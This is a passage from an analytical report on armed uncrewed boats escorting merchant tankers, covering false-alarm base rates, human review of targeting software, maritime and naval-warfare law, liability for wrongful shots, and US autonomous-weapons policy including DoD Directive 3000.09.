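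| Stage | Attackers | Harmless boats | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approaching boats | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Software raises an alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict reviewer approves | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Lenient reviewer approves | 98 | 899 | 10% |

Although the software sounds excellent, only about 9% of its alarms are real, because harmless boats far outnumber attackers. Human approval can mean review by either the strict or the lenient reviewer. Both miss the same extra attacker, but the strict reviewer spares about 900 harmless boats, while the lenient one approves fire on almost 900.

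The same calculation works for any series of checks:

odds after a check = odds before it × (share of attackers that pass ÷ share of harmless boats that pass)

The odds start at 1 to 999, and the software raises them 99-fold, to about 1 to 10. Approval by the strict reviewer multiplies those odds by another 9.9, making them roughly even, while approval by the lenient reviewer multiplies them by only 1.1. A reviewer who approves everything leaves them unchanged, which is the same as having no reviewer.

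The reviewer's accuracy has to be measured on boats that the software has already flagged. The harmless ones among them are those that look most like attackers, so a reviewer who easily dismisses ordinary fishing boats may dismiss far fewer of these. This is especially likely if the reviewer sees only the picture that misled the software.

Even the strict reviewer would be wrong about half the time, so a supervisor shouldn't fire on the basis of an alarm and a quick look alone. Suppose the escort then gives a warning, and 90% of the remaining harmless boats turn away while every attacker keeps coming. That would leave 98 attackers and ten harmless boats, so 91% of the targets would be attackers. This is a large improvement, but the American and Italian accounts of 2012 both describe fishing boats that kept coming after warnings.

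Real numbers could easily be worse. The false-alarm rate in Reifschneider's port-security tests was nearly five times the one assumed here.

### Would software make fewer mistakes?

People who want less human involvement can reply that panic and confusion caused much of this. Software doesn't panic or forget what a screen showed during a gun battle, and it may apply the same criteria more consistently. The Vincennes case supports their argument, since the ship's computers had the airliner's correct altitude the whole time.

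However, consistency helps only if the criteria separate attackers from everyone else. If the Navy's account is right, a program that fired at any fast boat that ignored two warnings while on a collision course would also have fired on the Rappahannock's fishermen. Crowe pointed out that the Vincennes's combat system wasn't designed to recognise types of aircraft. He thought that without the F-14 report, the airliner would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it in the same way. A program with that rule might have fired too, even without the effects of stress.

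Software can also repeat one mistake across a whole fleet, whereas different crews make different mistakes. A hundred escorts with the same software could all misjudge the same kind of boat. A senior Navy officer told TWZ that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem found after the Gettysburg shooting affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the combat system the ships share.

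A fair comparison would test people alone, software alone, and people working with software on the same encounters. It would count both attackers missed and harmless boats hit, because a system could avoid one of these mistakes entirely by always firing or never firing. The encounters would have to include disguised attackers, faulty sensors and fishermen who don't respond to warnings. Attackers would also have to be rare, because people who expect one every ten minutes behave differently from people who have seen none for a month.

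Finding out whether people or software would mistakenly attack fewer harmless vessels would take a very large number of encounters. If a system handles 3,000 harmless boats without a wrongful shot, a navy can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below one in 1,000. To have a good chance of telling an error rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, the navy would need nearly 50,000 harmless encounters for each arrangement. Simulations and recorded voyages could supply that many, but people may be quicker to shoot when they know nobody can die. There seems to be no public comparison for armed escorts, so it is too early to say which would make fewer mistakes.

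### What makes approval effective?

Approval is most useful when the supervisor has information that the software and other crew members haven't already interpreted. The display could show the camera picture first and hide the software's label until the supervisor has given a first opinion. This would add a few seconds, so it suits a boat several miles away better than one at 1,000 metres. The display should also show how old each track is and which sensors have faults, since the next shift may not know. A second supervisor is useful only if that person can also check the sensor data, which the Vincennes's task force commander couldn't do.

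Extra time helps if somebody uses it to look for evidence against the first judgment. A simple rule would be to ask, before any shot, what the target would look like if it were harmless. For Flight 655, the answer would have included a steady climb, which would have given the crew a reason to check the altitude.

Supervisors also need practice with the people and equipment they will rely on. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, suggested that missile exercises should include target drones that fly like airliners close to simulated attackers. Exercises for escort supervisors would similarly need to include fishing boats, some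 of which race towards the tanker to save their nets.

Giving supervisors the freedom to refuse an attack is harder. Rogers made his decision a year after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Stark hadn't fired back, and the US then changed its rules to stress that captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The investigators listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers. A supervisor ashore isn't afraid of dying, which should make it easier to hold fire. But a supervisor who expects more blame for a burning tanker than for a dead fisherman will still tend to approve attacks, whatever the law says about liability. The navy would have to back supervisors who hold fire for good reasons, even when they turn out to be wrong.

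The navy could also check whether supervisors are really judging the alarms. With the weapon locked, it could insert recorded false alarms into ordinary watches without telling the supervisor which ones they were. If a supervisor approved most of them, the navy would learn, before anyone was hurt, that the supervisor was adding very little protection.

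## What does the law of the sea and of naval warfare permit?

No treaty bans armed uncrewed boats, and a navy may use one to defend a ship from attack. But lawyers disagree about whether such a boat is a warship, a weapon or something in between. The answer affects whether other countries may seize it, where it may sail and what it may do in a war. For shipowners, the more pressing problem is that an escort from a country at war can make the ship it protects a lawful target.

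### Can a boat with nobody aboard be a warship?

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a warship is a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries marks showing its nationality. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

An uncrewed boat can meet most of the definition of a warship. It can count as a ship without people aboard, a navy can put its flag on the hull, and an officer can command it remotely. The dispute is about the crew requirement. *From technology to law*, a legal article on sea drones, reads the wording literally and argues that the crew must be physically aboard. On this reading, an armed boat with nobody aboard is a weapon, closer to a mine or a torpedo than to a frigate. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017),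 Michael Schmitt and David Goddard also thought such boats were unlikely to qualify as warships.

Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German law professor, argues the opposite in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He traces the definition back to 1856, when governments agreed to abolish privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade. Privateers often hired criminals, and governments wanted fighting ships under military discipline. Sailors who operate a boat from shore are under that discipline. He also helped write the Newport Manual, a guide to naval law from the US Naval War College. Its 2025 edition accepts that the officer and crew may be ashore or on another ship, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). The US Navy's legal handbook takes the same position.

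The historical argument is stronger than the literal reading when naval personnel operate the boat. The literal reading already allows the officer to command from ashore, so insisting that the sailors who carry out the orders be afloat is odd. Still, governments agreed to the word "manned", and a navy can't count on a foreign coastguard to interpret it the same way.

Other countries' practice doesn't settle whether uncrewed craft are warships. Australia classifies uncrewed craft as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine usually calls its Magura attack boats drones or weapons, and *From technology to law* found no public sign that it had registered them as ships. The Newport Manual also treats expendable boats full of explosives as weapons, although Article 29's definition of a warship refers to neither explosives nor expendability. A Corsair could therefore be a warship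 when on patrol but a weapon when sent to ram a naval base.

The Chinese research institute SCSPI objects that the United States is making law by itself. Its *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* calls the handbook's treatment of sea drones the most egregious example. China has a stake in this because it seized an American underwater drone in December 2016, as Schmitt and Goddard recount.

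A revision of the older guide to naval law, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), might narrow the disagreement. Heintschel von Heinegg, who later left the group of experts working on it, reports considerable opposition within the group at an earlier stage to counting some uncrewed craft as warships. The United Kingdom's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026) reports that a new series of meetings began in September 2025 and that the next was due in Singapore later in 2026. Even a finished revision wouldn't bind governments, because neither manual is a treaty.

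### What depends on the answer?

A warship has sovereign immunity, so other countries may not board, search or seize it in peacetime. UNCLOS also gives similar immunity to any ship that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. A navy's surveillance boat can therefore have immunity without being a warship, provided it counts as a ship.

In a war, only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, which include attacking enemy ships, searching merchant ships for military cargo and capturing them. Heintschel von Heinegg warns that uncrewed craft would have none of these rights if they weren't warships. *From technology to law* answers part of his objection well by arguing that the rights belong to the state, which may use an uncrewed boat as it would use a torpedo. A missile battery on land isn't a warship either, and it may fire at enemy ships. Status matters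 more for searches and captures, but those require a boarding party, which an uncrewed boat doesn't have.

| If the escort is | Immunity in peacetime | Passage through foreign territorial seas | Attacks on enemy ships in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warship | Yes | Yes, though some countries demand notice or permission | Yes |
| A naval auxiliary, or support vessel | Yes, on non-commercial service | Yes | No, apart from self-defence |
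| A weapon | Not from that status alone | No right of its own | The navy may use it as it would a torpedo |
| Part of the merchant ship | No | Same as the merchant ship | No, apart from self-defence |

### What is a boat on a towline?

Annati would put DARPA's towed escort in the last row, as an appendage of the merchant ship. The international collision regulations suggest instead that it is a separate vessel. They require a towed vessel to show its own lights, and they treat two hulls as one vessel only when one pushes the other and the connection is rigid. The escort is towed on a line and has its own engine and operators. But those rules are about lights, and a port authority or an insurer could still take Annati's view.

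Ownership is a bigger obstacle to warship status. A warship has to belong to the armed forces, but DARPA wants a contractor to own the boat. It isn't clear whether "belonging" requires ownership or only control. The San Remo Manual's definition of an auxiliary is easier to meet, because it covers vessels that the armed forces either own or exclusively control.

But an auxiliary must also be on non-commercial service. A boat that guards the Navy's supply ships clearly meets this requirement, but one that a container line pays to escort its ship may not, even if a sailor controls it. The Navy could avoid most of this problem by chartering the boats itself and providing escort as a public service, but shipping companies would then no longer pay for the boats directly.

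A craft's claim to warship status would also be weaker if contractors operated it and sailors decided only whether to fire, because even the more generous reading depends on military discipline. According to CIMSEC, the US Navy has used uncrewed boats that contractors own and operate, but mostly for surveillance.

If the tanker flies Liberia's flag and the boat is American, Washington also needs a legal basis for protecting the tanker. According to the Lieber Institute, the Newport Manual's new section on merchant ships makes the flag state mainly responsible for protecting them. Liberia could provide the legal basis by consenting before the voyage. Any country's navy may act against pirates on the high seas.

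### Foreign ports and territorial seas

The merchant ship would release the towed boat before reaching port. Foreign countries can refuse to admit armed naval craft to their ports, so the Navy would need a country willing to host the boats near each end of the route, or a ship at sea to collect them.

The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it, but under UNCLOS, passage is not innocent if the ship launches an aircraft. Launching the escort's tethered drone would probably count. If the drone cannot be launched, the supervisor has only the boat's own cameras, which are mounted low and can't see nearly as far, in coastal waters where fishing boats are often most concentrated.

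The rules are looser in straits that connect two areas of open sea, where ships have a right of transit passage that the coastal states can't suspend. Under the San Remo Manual, warships and auxiliaries of countries at war may launch aircraft and keep electronic watch while crossing a neutral strait, but they may not start offensive operations there. An escort could therefore defend its tanker but couldn't chase the attackers back to their mothership.

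The Strait of Hormuz lies within the territorial seas of Iran and Oman. Oman maintains that it is neutral in the war, but Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* (2026) notes that Iran's strikes on Omani territory may have made it a party to the conflict anyway. If so, the law permits both sides to fight in Omani waters as well as Iranian ones. A supervisor can't resolve that question in 73 seconds, so the navy would have to settle it before the voyage and mark the boundaries on the supervisor's map.

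### Does an escort make the tanker a target?

In a war, merchant ships are civilian objects, and a warring state generally may not attack them. One exception is a ship sailing under convoy of enemy warships. Iran's enemies include the United States, so a neutral tanker escorted by an American warship can lose its protection. According to Just Security, Iran wouldn't have to try to capture the tanker before attacking it. Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) finds only that Iran's right to attack US warships might extend to convoys they run. Any attack would still have to comply with the rules on precautions and civilian harm.

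Bamnios (2026) explains in *The Use of Convoys and the Risk of Having Convoys* that a convoy of American ships would still be open to attack if a neutral warship, such as a French frigate, joined it. The only arrangement he calls "legally waterproof" is neutral warships escorting neutral merchant ships. Such a convoy is exempt even from searches, as long as the escort's government guarantees that the merchant ships aren't carrying military cargo for the enemy. The San Remo Manual also requires the warship and the merchant ship to have the same flag, or their flag states to have an agreement. The Newport Manual omits that condition.

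The exemption from searches depends on a neutral *warship*, so a neutral navy that sent an uncrewed escort would want it to count as one. A country at war might prefer that its escort not count as a warship, because if an American towed boat is only a weapon or an auxiliary, the tanker isn't literally under convoy of an enemy warship.

That argument probably wouldn't protect the tanker for long. Under the San Remo Manual, a neutral merchant ship also loses protection if it assists the enemy's intelligence system, and a tanker towing cameras that feed tracks to US Navy operators comes close to doing that. American forces in the Gulf have mostly guarded an area and avoided describing this as escort of individual ships, so the ships can more easily argue that they aren't in a convoy. That would be much harder to argue with a missile boat tied to the stern.

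A shipowner might still accept the boat, because Iran has attacked many merchant ships it had no right to attack, and legal protection matters less when the attacker ignores it. The owner would have more reason to refuse in a war where the attacker spares neutral ships that sail alone.

### Are merchant ships allowed to carry weapons?

UNCLOS does not ban merchant ships from carrying arms in peacetime, and the decision is mainly for the flag state. Annati writes that merchant ships may not carry arms in peacetime, which is wrong as a general statement. Many flag states have allowed private armed guards since Somali piracy peaked in about 2011. Such guards turned back the skiff in the Gulf of Aden in November 2026.

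Annati is more accurate about ports, where the host country's firearms laws apply. Some countries make it so hard to bring in rifles that security companies store them on ships anchored offshore. Host countries would object much more strongly to missiles. A flag state's permission for four guards with rifles also doesn't cover a missile launcher.

The size of the weapon also matters in war. Under the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship can become a target if it carries arms that could damage a warship, as a Hellfire missile could, but light weapons for use against pirates don't count. A neutral merchant ship can't be attacked merely for being armed. In principle, a neutral tanker with its own missiles is therefore safer from lawful attack than one escorted by an American destroyer, but only while the tanker is acting on its own behalf. If US Navy personnel control the missiles, Iran could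 argue that the tanker is taking part in the war.

### Pirates and enemy forces

An escort needs different rules for a Somali pirate skiff and an Iranian fast boat, though the two may look alike on camera. Pirates are criminals, so peacetime limits apply to force used against them, even when the escort's country is at war with somebody else.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described those limits in 1999, in the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case, after a Guinean patrol boat had fired on an oil tanker. To stop a ship, a patrol should begin with a signal that can be seen or heard. If that fails, it can take other steps, such as firing across the bows. It may use force against the ship only as a last resort and after a further warning. The case was about law enforcement, and a defender facing a sudden attack may have to skip steps. An escort armed only with missiles would always have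 to skip the shot across the bows.

Self-defence also has to be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if nothing milder would stop the threat in time, and proportionate only if it goes no further than stopping the threat requires. The same tests apply to uncrewed craft, but the absence of a crew changes the result. A sailor on a patrol boat may have to shoot at 300 metres to stay alive, whereas the supervisor of an uncrewed escort can let a skiff come right up to it, or put the escort in the skiff's way, because the worst outcome is a damaged boat. Killing people to prevent that damage would rarely be justified. The tanker's crew still need protection, so the supervisor doesn't have to wait until pirates are climbing the tanker's side before using force.

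The supervisor has more freedom against an enemy in wartime. Once the supervisor has positively identified an enemy warship, the escort may attack it without warning, even if the warship isn't attacking anyone. The supervisor therefore mainly has to establish whether a vessel belongs to the enemy's forces, and its intent matters less. "Proportionality" also has a different meaning in wartime, which is that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage of the attack. Firing a missile at an enemy gunboat could still be unlawful if a crowded ferry were passing behind it.

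Small coastal fishing boats, including the enemy's, are exempt from attack as long as they are only fishing. If there is doubt about whether an exempt vessel is being used for military action, the San Remo Manual requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. Even if the boat has broken the terms of its exemption, an attack is lawful only if diverting or capturing it isn't feasible and the other conditions are met.

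The requirement that capture be impossible is better read as covering the helicopters and crewed ships within reach as well as the uncrewed boat, because commanders also have a duty to choose methods that reduce harm to civilians. If only the boat counted, a navy might claim that the requirement is always met, since an uncrewed boat can't capture anyone. The navy would then gain more freedom to kill by sending a less capable escort.

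### Lookout and rescue

The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by any other suitable means. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* asks how a vessel with nobody aboard could do this. Cameras and microphones may well satisfy the rule if a supervisor is watching their feeds. The case is weaker when one supervisor has ten craft on one screen, and if the link is lost, the lookout depends on software alone. The towed boat has an advantage because the tanker's officers keep watch for both vessels.

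Rescue duties are harder to apply to uncrewed vessels. UNCLOS requires governments to make the master of a ship help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as the master can do so without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers. An uncrewed boat has no crew to endanger, so the usual reason for staying away doesn't apply, but it can't lift an injured person out of the water. In wartime, the Second Geneva Convention requires both sides to take all possible measures after a battle to search for the shipwrecked and wounded. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) raises the question of how the peacetime rescue treaties fit with such wartime rules.

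At a minimum, the supervisor should report the survivors' position to rescue authorities and keep a camera on them. A life raft that the boat can drop would also help. A towed boat can't stay at the scene unless it releases the towline or the tanker stops, and stopping could endanger the tanker.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, describes a new safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The IMO adopted the voluntary code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Under the code, every ship keeps a master with overall responsibility, who need not be aboard, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to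 adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The mandatory code would take effect nearly three years after DARPA's demonstrators are due.

The code isn't written for armed naval craft, and the safety convention behind it exempts warships. It could still influence how courts and insurers define careful remote operation. A contractor who wants the towed boat treated as commercial in port may struggle to argue that the commercial standard is irrelevant.

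### What the mine rules offer

Governments first limited unattended naval weapons in 1907, after mines laid in the Russo-Japanese War had endangered merchant ships. Under the Eighth Hague Convention, an anchored mine that explodes on contact must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a drifting one must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

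The convention allows a weapon to go off with nobody watching, but requires it to disarm itself once it is no longer where its owner meant it to be. The later San Remo Manual adds that a navy must record where it lays mines, may not lay them in neutral waters, and must announce armed mines unless they can explode only against military targets.

None of this directly binds an armed escort, which isn't a contact mine. *From technology to law* proposes extending the idea by requiring an uncrewed boat to neutralise itself within an hour of losing contact with its operator. The principle is sensible, but an hour is far too long for a boat with missiles. In that time a mine might drift a mile or two with the current, while an escort following a tanker at 14 knots covers 14 nautical miles and meets traffic that no supervisor has seen. A limit of a minute or two would be closer to the purpose of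 the 1907 rule.

### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

Suppose a supervisor in the US Navy approves a missile strike on a skiff, and it kills four fishermen. The United States is responsible for what its sailors do on duty, whether the mistake began with the supervisor or the software. It would also be responsible if contractors operated the uncrewed boat on the Navy's instructions. Italy was likewise responsible for its marines on the Enrica Lexie. Governments often pay compensation without accepting that they broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

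Criminal responsibility is much narrower. A war crime generally requires intent, or in some courts recklessness, so an honest mistake usually isn't one. A supervisor who approved the shot without looking could be punished for negligence under military law. Commanders are responsible for unlawful orders they give, and for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about. A commander who had one person supervise ten escorts, after exercises had shown that two were too many, may deserve more of the blame than the supervisor. If everyone followed reasonable procedures and the software mislabelled the skiff, there may be nobody to prosecute.

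The contractor could face a claim over faulty equipment, but American law gives military suppliers a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about but the government didn't. A company that hid a known fault in its boat-recognition software would lose that protection.

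The shipowner normally wouldn't be responsible for a shot that the Navy controlled, but could be if the master had a say in it. A master who told the supervisor, without checking, that no fishing boats were nearby would have contributed to the deaths. A master who had the power to stop the shot and didn't use it might also have contributed. This is another reason for DARPA to define the master's role.

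The fishermen's families may sue the shipowner in any case. Foreign courts generally can't hear claims over the US Navy's military acts or seize its vessels, but they can often hold a merchant ship in port until its owner provides security for a claim. The tanker is the only part of the escort arrangement that regularly calls at foreign ports. The tanker's owner would be wise to get a written promise from the US government to cover such claims before taking a boat in tow.

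## What human control do weapons rules require?

Neither American policy nor any treaty requires a person to approve every shot. Governments haven't yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. An armed escort that fires only with human approval would easily meet the American rules. One that fires by itself to protect a tanker might also be allowed, but it is unclear how senior the officials approving the system would have to be.

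### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American policy on weapons that can act by themselves. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates.

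The judgment can therefore come well before the shot, when a commander sets the limits within which an escort may fire. The directive is more specific about testing, training and controls than about the judgment itself. The military has to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Operators need training in what the system can't do, and controls that show clearly what state it is in. The Gettysburg's new shift needed such controls, because they didn't know that their friend-or-foe equipment was failing.

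The directive doesn't cover unarmed boats, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. It might therefore not cover a Hellfire missile that someone guides with a laser, but it would probably still cover the software that finds and tracks targets for the boat.

### Where does approval end?

A supervisor can approve fire on one boat, on a group, or on anything that comes too close. The directive distinguishes the last two by allowing a semi-autonomous weapon to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class or type of target.

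A supervisor who approves six numbered tracks has selected the targets, so the escort is a semi-autonomous weapon. If the supervisor instead approves "any fast boat within half a mile", the software selects the targets and the escort is an autonomous weapon.

Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks. The same problem arises at sea if an operator approves an attack on a group of six boats and the boats scatter. The approval still makes sense if the escort's software keeps track of all six. But if the software loses two behind a dhow and later finds two that look similar, treating them as the same boats is in effect a new choice of target.

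A weapon's category also depends on how a navy uses it. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A navy could run an escort craft the same way. But adding an automatic mode for shooting down drones would bring the craft under the rules for autonomous weapons, even if an operator still had to approve every shot at a boat.

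### Would an escort need senior review?

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the US military puts it into service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the head of research for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second.

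The US Department of Defense exempts some weapons from this review, though not from testing or legal checks. Two of the exemptions might help an escort. Both apply only to "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage, and only to attacks on "materiel", meaning roughly equipment as opposed to people:

- **Defence of crewed platforms and bases** against time-critical or saturation attacks. This fits a warship's Phalanx gun well.
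- **Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels** that the military has deployed.

Neither exemption clearly fits an uncrewed boat that defends a merchant ship. The exemption for crewed platforms arguably applies, because a tanker has people aboard and the text doesn't specify a warship or an American ship. The exemption also covers "networked" defence, which suggests that the weapon need not be on the ship it protects.

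The exemption may not cover armed uncrewed boats that escort merchant ships. In a Pentagon document, "personnel" could easily mean the Pentagon's own people, which would leave out merchant sailors on a Liberian tanker. The exemption is also for "local defense", which describes a boat on a towline better than a fast boat that intercepts attackers five miles ahead.

The broad reading is somewhat more convincing, because nothing in the directive excludes merchant ships. But an attack by a single fast boat that leaves a supervisor 42 seconds to decide may not count as "time-critical", a term the directive doesn't define. The case would be easier to make for six boats at once. The Navy would be wise to consult the Pentagon working group that advises on whether a weapon needs senior review.

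The exemption for uncrewed vessels is much clearer, and it doesn't require the attack to be sudden. The directive therefore gives firmer support to an escort that fires automatically to save itself than to one that fires to save the tanker's crew. This strange result is easy to exploit. An attacker heading for a tanker will often come within a few hundred metres of the boat towed behind it, so a navy could describe almost any shot as defence of the boat.

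The term "materiel" is also unclear in some cases. An explosive boat with nobody aboard is plainly equipment, but a crewed speedboat is harder to classify because a weapon aimed at the boat kills the people in it. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary for the definition. The safest course would be to allow automatic fire only at uncrewed targets.

Another exemption covers weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, even without a human supervisor. An escort could jam an incoming drone's radio on its own. It could probably also dazzle a boat's camera, but it couldn't dazzle the person steering the boat.

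| What the escort does | Type of weapon under the directive | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at boats a supervisor has picked, singly or as a fixed list | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires at attackers to defend the tanker unless a supervisor stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Unclear |
| Fires at attackers to defend itself unless a supervisor stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if the target is materiel |
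| Fires within preset limits after losing its link | Autonomous, with nobody able to stop it | Almost certainly |
| Jams a drone's radio | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |

### What about a lost link?

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications, so its general provisions apply. The ban on new targets mentioned earlier follows from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Such a weapon may still finish an engagement that its supervisor has approved.

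The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get more input from the operator. A jammed escort can't get that input, so it has to stop. In the earlier example of two boats, the supervisor's approval lasted 60 seconds and the first boat needed 49 seconds to reach the line. The escort could fire only within those 60 seconds.

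An escort that keeps defending the tanker automatically after its link fails would almost certainly lose its exemption, unless a sailor aboard the tanker could stop it through a cable. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even when the system fails, and the directive's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. An operator ashore could not end the engagement without the link.

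The senior officials could still approve a weapon that loses the exemption. They would have to verify, among other things, that its design and intended use account for the risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which would be easy to claim after attacks on 150 merchant ships.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or the Pentagon keeps the results secret.

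Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. It says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce one. The Navy could test such a craft at sea before the second review, because the directive doesn't count tests and exercises as fielding.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review of it every year. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and there was no public sign of it in early December. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to current policy, though an unpublished revision is possible, since the Pentagon changed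 its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

The memorandum hints at what the revision might contain. Trump wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also to keep military AI reliable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human veto would meet that definition as long as the communications link works. An escort that keeps fighting after losing contact would have trouble meeting it.

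The memorandum could affect Pulling Guard directly because it requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it significantly without approval. The contractor that owned a towed boat would presumably have to give up any remote switch that could turn it off during a voyage, and get government approval before changing how the software classifies boats. Giving up the switch would prevent a payment dispute from leaving a tanker undefended. The approval requirement could slow the repair of a dangerous fault, unless the Navy can approve changes quickly.

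A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, that host countries might then withdraw access to bases and airspace, and that enemies might provoke such incidents on purpose. This worry is realistic for escorts because they need harbours near the shipping lanes, and an enemy who wanted them expelled could try to lure one into firing at a fishing boat.

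Hegseth has since sped up approvals for weapons against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, under a memo he signed on 28 September, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Commanders should count delay as a risk, and anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on using the weapons in operations, but it could help the Defense Innovation Unit's armed boats reach service sooner, since their main job is shooting down drones. Ten days is very little time to review an interceptor that could also hit a helicopter, though it may be enough for one that only hits drones.

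The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the organisers planned to give the military services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026. Permanent careers in robotics could help produce the experienced supervisors that uncrewed escorts would need.

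### Is a human "always in the loop"?

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how the military chooses targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes the doctrine's new chapter on the future. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions. The chapter foresees systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply those guidelines.

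A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The claim about AI can be true today without contradicting a chapter about the future. But a Phalanx gun in automatic mode does select and fire at targets, so the claim holds only if the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's older software as AI. "Critical operational decisions" could mean every shot an escort fires, or only the decision to switch on its automatic mode.

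The doctrine would probably have little direct effect on an escort. A supervisor with 73 seconds to deal with a fast boat would have no time for a formal targeting process and would rely on rules of engagement and self-defence. But the chapter shows that military planners expect to move from requiring human approval towards giving humans a veto. A navy that buys escorts requiring human approval today may later face pressure to switch them to a veto.

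### Does the Pentagon follow its own AI principles?

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles and its plan for "responsible AI", so an escort's safeguards depend partly on whether the Pentagon carries out that plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the plan's progress on 14 October 2026. In April, 29 of the plan's 64 parts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. A council where the services could resolve problems together didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

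GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Monitoring is particularly important for an escort because software trained on boats in one region may misjudge boats in another, and the Navy would find out only by checking the software's classifications after real voyages.

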